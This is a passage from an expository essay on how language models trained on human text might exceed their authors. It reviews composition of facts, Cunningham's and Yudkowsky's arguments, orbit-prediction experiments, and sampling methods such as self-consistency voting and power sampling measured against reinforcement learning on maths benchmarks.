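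They also offer a theoretical reason to expect generalization. A network could memorise every two-fact statement separately, or it could store the single facts and a general rule for chaining them. Memorising takes at least one entry per two-fact statement in the training data, while chaining takes one entry per single fact plus a fixed number for the rule. If training favours the simpler solution, the network should learn to chain once the two-fact statements outnumber the single facts by more than that fixed number.

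Real training seems less tidy. In their own experiment, the model failed on about two thirds of the test even though the 80,000 two-fact statements outnumbered the 54,500 single facts. The fixed overhead may be high in a real network, or training may not find the simplest solution even when the data favour it.

### Cunningham's five mechanisms

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, had already described versions of these three routes, called noise, specialization and interpolation, along with two more, priors and tacit knowledge. The post includes a small mathematical model of the routes.

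In the model, a question is a list of attributes, each either 1 or −1. The true answer is the sum of the attributes, each multiplied by a hidden weight. People observe some true answers, estimate the weights from them, and write down their own answers. A computer then learns from what they wrote.

Suppose the hidden weights are 5, 2 and 1. Ann observes that (1, 1, 1) gives 8 and that (1, −1, 1) gives 4. She can tell from the difference that the second weight is 2, but she knows only that the first and third add up to 6. Ben observes that (1, 1, 1) gives 8 and (1, 1, −1) gives 6, so he knows that the third weight is 1 and that the first two add up to 7.

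The right answer for (1, −1, −1) is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. In Cunningham's model, people who know only the sum of two weights assume the two are equal, so Ann answers 3 − 2 − 3 = −2 and Ben answers 3.5 − 3.5 − 1 = −1. A computer trained on both sets of observations can work out all three weights and answers 2, which neither Ann nor Ben could have done with confidence.

This works only because Ann and Ben wrote down what they had observed. Cunningham conjectures that if they instead answered every possible question, guessing where necessary, the computer would learn the average of their estimated weights. It would answer −1.5 to the new question, and would even get one of Ann's own questions wrong, giving 2.5 where she had observed 4. Cunningham concludes that language models work so well only because people tend to write about what they know.

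On some subjects, people with mistaken beliefs write much of the text. The people who write most about astrology, for example, generally believe in it, and when Cunningham asked GPT-4 about Virgos in October 2023, it listed their supposed traits as fact.

The computer in the Ann and Ben example also has a large advantage, because it is told at the start that answers are weighted sums. A language model has to learn the form of the answers, and the two-fact experiment suggests it may learn this only partly.

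Tacit knowledge is the ability to recognise something without being able to explain or produce it. Many people can tell that a speech is persuasive but could not write one. A computer that has learned their judgments can search for the text they would rate highest. Cunningham cites a system whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time, but warns that the human writers may not have been trying to write what the raters valued. That system learned from ratings as well as examples, so its training went beyond imitation.

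The last mechanism is priors. A computer may make better assumptions about the world than people do. Suppose a collection of astronomical records follows a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. Cunningham suggests that a language model's answer should then depend on the wording of the prompt. If asked where Venus will be on June 16, the model should answer as an astronomer of the time would. If given the opening "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should continue with the true position, because that is what such records contain. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people in this way.

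### Records of things their authors did not foresee

The Venus prompt relies on the fact that people often write down things they could not have predicted. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, uses this fact to argue that training on human text does not limit a model to human ability. One example is a list in which each line gives a product of two primes and then the primes. An author can choose 739 and 853 and multiply them to get 630,367, but predicting the rest of the line from 630,367 requires factoring it. Factoring is much harder than multiplying, and nobody knows how to do it in practice when the primes are large enough. The results section of a scientific paper is a more ordinary example, since the researchers had to run the experiment to find out what to write.

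This argument is compatible with the theorem for equally weighted demonstrators. In the theorem, a demonstrator's score measures what they wrote. The author of the list wrote the right factors every time, so a perfect imitator only matches that record. But the author knew the primes before writing the product and might well fail to factor a number someone else chose. An imitator can therefore exceed an author's ability without exceeding the author's recorded performance.

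*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe to argue that this is possible. Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night but never found the laws behind its motion. Kepler later used Brahe's measurements to discover that planets move in ellipses. An AI trained on text up to 1601 would predict Brahe's notebooks better if it could work out when Mars would appear to reverse direction. Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its predictions, so it would strengthen any part of the network that could work this out, even though Brahe could not.

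### What training achieves

The argument correctly shows that the training objective still rewards improvement beyond the human level, but not that training will produce a model that gets there. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one commenter objected that we can infer little about what a system will do from what its loss function favours. Yudkowsky replied that he was only answering people who think imitating human text cannot lead to anything smarter than its authors. The supplement also separates the argument from the question of whether current designs, training methods and data are good enough.

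How much a skill reduces the loss also affects whether a model learns it. There are 143 three-digit primes, so a model that guesses among them has a loss of about 5 on the first factor of 630,367, while a model that can factor has a loss of almost zero. If one in a billion training tokens is such a factor, learning to factor reduces the average loss by about 0.000000005. Training is likely to use the network's limited capacity for more common patterns first.

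An experiment with planets resembles the Brahe story. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter network on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions, even in systems it had never seen. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and looked for a formula that matched its answers. They got a different nonsensical formula from each of five samples of solar systems, and some of the formulas did not involve distance. When they gave a comparison model the planets' masses, positions and velocities directly, its answers followed Newton's law in every sample.

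So a network can predict orbits extremely well without learning the law that governs them. This only partly answers the Brahe argument, which requires accurate predictions of Mars, not a theory of gravity. But the network trained on 20 billion tokens of error-free data, vastly more than Brahe recorded. Rough rules learned from a few notebooks might not predict nearly as well, and knowing the law would matter much more.

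Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated initial code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates and added noise during training, a similar network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it began to represent forces, as in Newton's theory.

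All of these networks were trained to predict the next position, but they learned different things, so the objective alone does not determine what a model will learn. Liu and colleagues also used simpler orbits around a single sun, and they knew which law they were looking for when they chose the restrictions. A researcher in 1601 would not have known that the last few positions were enough.

Today's strongest models have had so much post-training that they are poor evidence on whether imitation can exceed the best demonstrators. For that reason, a later review of Yudkowsky's post called the abilities of a model trained only to predict human text an academic matter. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, but this does not show what prediction alone can achieve.

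Models trained only on old text are a better test. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists several, including Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured how well such models predict descriptions of historical events. Their predictions start getting worse around the date their training text ends and stay worse for later events. These results show no sign of unusual foresight, but hardly anyone at the time foresaw those events either. A fairer test would use quantities that people regularly recorded and tried to forecast, such as harvests or prices, and compare the model's predictions with forecasts published at the time.

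## Voting and sharpened sampling in language models

A chess move is a few characters long, so sampling at low temperature is close to voting on whole moves. A worked solution to a maths problem can run to hundreds of tokens, and two samples will almost never match word for word, so there is no most common solution to choose. To denoise long answers, a program has to vote on something shorter, such as the final number, or compare whole answers by the probability the model gives them.

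Either approach could in principle work on an imitator. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator writes each answer as a randomly chosen author would, so forty samples are like a poll of forty authors. Lowering the temperature of each token is not equivalent to taking such a poll.

### Likely tokens and likely answers

Suppose a model can begin an answer with token A or token B. A has a probability of 40% and only one possible continuation. B has a probability of 60% and six equally likely continuations, so each complete answer that starts with B has a probability of 10%. The most likely complete answer starts with A, but greedy decoding picks B because it selects the most likely token at each step.

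A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the two openings, which lowers A's share to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 31%. Squaring the probabilities of the seven complete answers instead raises A's share to 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01) = 73%.

| Method | Chance of A's answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 on each token | 31% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% |
| Squared probabilities of whole answers | 73% |
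| Likeliest whole answer | 100% |

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two methods differ in general. Low temperature adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow a token and then raises the total to a power. The other method raises the probability of each complete answer y to a power α and then adds:

p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ_y′ p(y′)^α

They call this the power distribution. It favours a token that leads to one very likely answer over a token that leads to many unlikely ones.

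A likely answer isn't always a good one, though. If B's six continuations are six different mistakes, A's answer may well be right. But if all six reach the same correct number in different ways, and A is a tempting shortcut to a wrong one, the correct number has a total probability of 60%. A vote on final numbers would then pick it, while the power distribution would still favour A.

### Voting on the final answer

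Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of vote, which they call self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted four language models to write out their reasoning, sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer.

In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. Under greedy decoding, Google's PaLM subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two of its sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different calculations. Voting helps because wrong solutions are less likely than correct ones to agree with each other.

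On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of the largest PaLM model from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. A much weaker model, UL2, improved from 4.1% to 7.3%. The gains were smaller on some other tasks. On a test of common sense, for example, PaLM improved from 79.0% to 80.7%. Voting also did much better than sampling the same number of solutions and keeping the most probable one.

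So denoising carries over to long answers, at least when they end in something short that a program can compare. But the gain is measured against the model's own greedy answers. As with the reading test in *Transcendence*, nobody measured how well the people who wrote the training text would have done, and many of them could surely solve more than 74% of grade-school problems.

More samples help only up to a point. As their number grows, the vote converges to the model's most common answer to each question, so accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is right.

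### Sampling the answers a model finds likely

Many tasks have no short final answer to vote on, but a program can use the model's own probabilities instead. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the answers it is most certain of. They stress that sharpening only makes the model's existing knowledge easier to reach and can't create new information. This helps because scoring a given answer is easy, while finding the most likely one can be extremely hard.

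They tested the idea by sampling 50 answers at temperature 1 and keeping the most likely one. Across seven models and six tasks, this always beat a single sample. It beat greedy decoding on at least one task for every model, but not in every case. It could hurt performance when the model was poor at the task, because the model's probabilities were then a poor indicator of which answers were correct. It also hurt GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on GSM8K, because the most likely answers tended to be short ones that skipped the reasoning.

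This bias toward short answers arises because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token answer has a probability of 35% and a hundred-token answer 0.003%.

Karan and Du tried to sample from the power distribution itself, with α = 4. No program can list every possible answer, so theirs writes a draft and keeps revising it. It picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and compares the two versions. A more probable version usually replaces the old one, and a less probable version sometimes does. The program works through the answer in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten revisions per block, and generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Like Allie's search, it explores possible continuations before making a choice, but it scores them by their probability instead of by who is likely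 to win.

They compared the results with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that here rewarded the model for correct answers to maths problems. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) later added other methods, including their own faster sampler. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on 500 competition problems (MATH500) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

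| Method | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 27.8% |
| Temperature 0.25 on each token | 69.0% | 35.3% |
| Likeliest of 32 answers | 68.4% | 34.3% |
| Vote among 16 answers | 78.9% | 38.4% |
| Karan and Du's sampler | 74.8% | 38.9% |
| Ji and colleagues' sampler | 75.8% | 40.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 39.9% |

The power samplers came close to reinforcement learning without training or checking answers, but low temperature alone provided 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Karan and Du's sampler gained on MATH500. A plain vote did at least as well as reinforcement learning on MATH500, though it had to generate 16 answers. With the more general Qwen2.5-7B, the vote scored 67.0%, behind both power samplers (about 71%) and reinforcement learning (74.0%). Differences of a few points mean little, since the margin of error is about 4 points on MATH500 and 7 on GPQA.

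Karan and Du also report that their sampler beats reinforcement learning on the HumanEval programming problems, by 59.8 percentage points with the small model Phi-3.5-mini and by 4 to 6 points with the two Qwen models. This comparison is unfair because the reinforcement learning used only maths problems, and it lowered Phi-3.5-mini's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

### Does the power distribution explain the gains?

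Later work in 2026 made power sampling much faster. *Power-SMC* (2026), for example, extends many partial answers in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. It runs 7 to 40 times as fast as Karan and Du's method, with similar accuracy.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) that none of these programs samples from the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. Karan and Du's sampler increasingly behaves like a simple search that accepts a revision only if it is more probable. When Talwar and colleagues ran Power-SMC with 64 partial answers, only six distinct beginnings remained at the end.

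They then tried a much cruder method, which writes 16 answers at once and, after every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. On MATH500 this brought Qwen2.5-7B to 70.0%, almost the same as Power-SMC's 70.6% and well above the 63.1% from low temperature alone. Looking for likely answers seems to help, but the exact distribution hardly matters.

To test the power distribution directly, Talwar and colleagues trained models to match it. This worked best on a post-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 78.4% on MATH500, compared with 75.4% at low temperature. The base model collapsed into answers that were far too short. The other samplers avoid this problem because they never get close enough to the power distribution to produce it.

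The benefit also depends on how hard the problems are. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Karan and Du's sampler on Qwen3-4B-Base. It raised accuracy on MATH500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, but over eight runs it solved 400 problems at least once, while ordinary sampling solved 408. The sampler mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time, which is the effect expected of denoising.

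On the AIME, a much harder American mathematics competition, the sampler scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems and 13.8% on the 2025 problems, while greedy decoding scored 16.7% and 13.3%. Each year has only 30 problems, so these differences are small, but they show no consistent gain. Long answers probably explain part of this result. The share of answers that never reached a final result rose from 12.2% to 22.4% under power sampling, and more answers got stuck in repetition.

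### When the likely answer is wrong

*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses when sharpening helps, using the gap δ between the average log-probability of correct answers and that of wrong ones. If P is the total probability of a correct answer under the power distribution, differentiating with respect to α gives

dP/dα = P(1 − P) · δ

A little more sharpening helps if correct answers are on average more likely than incorrect ones, and hurts if they aren't. This gap in likelihood varies between questions, so no single value of α suits them all.

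Sharpening can make a vote less accurate even while making correct answers more probable. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, sampled eight solutions per problem from three models and compared an equal vote with one that weighted each solution as the power distribution would. The weighted vote scored lower in seven of nine tests. In the worst case, on olympiad-style maths problems, accuracy fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% for a single sample.

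The reason is the same as in the example of A and B. Several correct solutions of moderate probability can together outvote a wrong one, but raising each probability to a power first lets the single most likely solution win. In one case that Yang and colleagues examined, sharpening raised the average probability of a correct solution from 43% to 46%, but the correct answer went from 13 percentage points ahead of its strongest rival to 7 points behind.

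Neither method can correct a shared misconception, for the same reason that greedy play repeats a blunder most players make.

Polling several different models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models each answered 80% of the questions correctly and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

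*Odds Law* gives a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of extra voters. With n voters and a correlation of γ between them, *Odds Law* (2026) puts the effective number of independent voters at

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

With a correlation of 0.1 between voters, a vote among a thousand is about as steady as a vote among ten independent voters. A steady vote can still be wrong. If a shared cause makes most voters wrong on some questions, adding more voters will not correct those answers.

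Repeated runs of one model can be even less informative. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models predicted how individuals would vote. Claude made the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, so five runs were no more accurate than one.

### Where imitation ends

Voting and sharpening use only the probabilities the imitator already has, while checking answers adds outside information, for example by running code against tests or comparing a final number with the known solution. Checking helps even without further training. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and a particular wrong one 40% of the time, a vote will choose the wrong one. With a reliable checker, 22 samples are enough to find the right answer 90% of the time.

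*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to produce sharpened answers directly, so whether the model's weights change is not the dividing line. On 250 MATH500 problems, generating 16 candidates raised the original model's score by 12.4 points, and the trained model achieved 11.6 points of that gain with a single answer. The training reduced the computation needed to produce a sharpened answer without using information about which answers were right.

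The mathematics of reinforcement learning makes the distinction clear. A common version rewards the model but penalises it for moving away from its original probabilities p(y). If r(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

p*(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning with the model's own log-probability as the reward produces exactly the power distribution. This process uses no outside information. A reward from a checker has a different effect. Suppose the right answer in the example is one of B's, with a probability of 10%. Squaring the probabilities of all seven answers lowers that probability to 4.5%. A reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, with β = 0.25, raises it to 86%.

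Some of what reinforcement learning achieves may still be sharpening. Talwar and colleagues cite experiments in which models improved at maths even when the reward was only weakly related to correctness, or was the model's own confidence. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers less varied, as sharpening would. When Ji and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem, 83.3% were duplicates after reinforcement learning, compared with 62.5% under their power sampler. An improvement after training on checked answers therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything new from the checker.

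The models that produced the new mathematical results of 2026 were almost certainly trained on checked answers, so those results are not evidence of what imitation alone can achieve.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured the difference on a small scale. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on maths problems with checked answers, after removing any that duplicated the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the 2024 and 2025 problems, the trained model scored about 23% each year, compared with the power sampler's 9.6% and 13.8%.

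They also let the original model write the answers but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. Accuracy reached 18.4%, which recovered nearly the whole gain. Using the original model's own top choice at those points, after the same opening word, gave only 14.7%. So the original model could write almost all of a good solution but needed the trained model's choices at a few points.

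Part of the gain came from the opening word. The trained model began its answers with "Alright", and making the base model start with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues cite earlier work that traces this opening to Qwen3's training data. If that data included solutions written by models that had learned from checked answers, even the base model was imitating those models as well as people.
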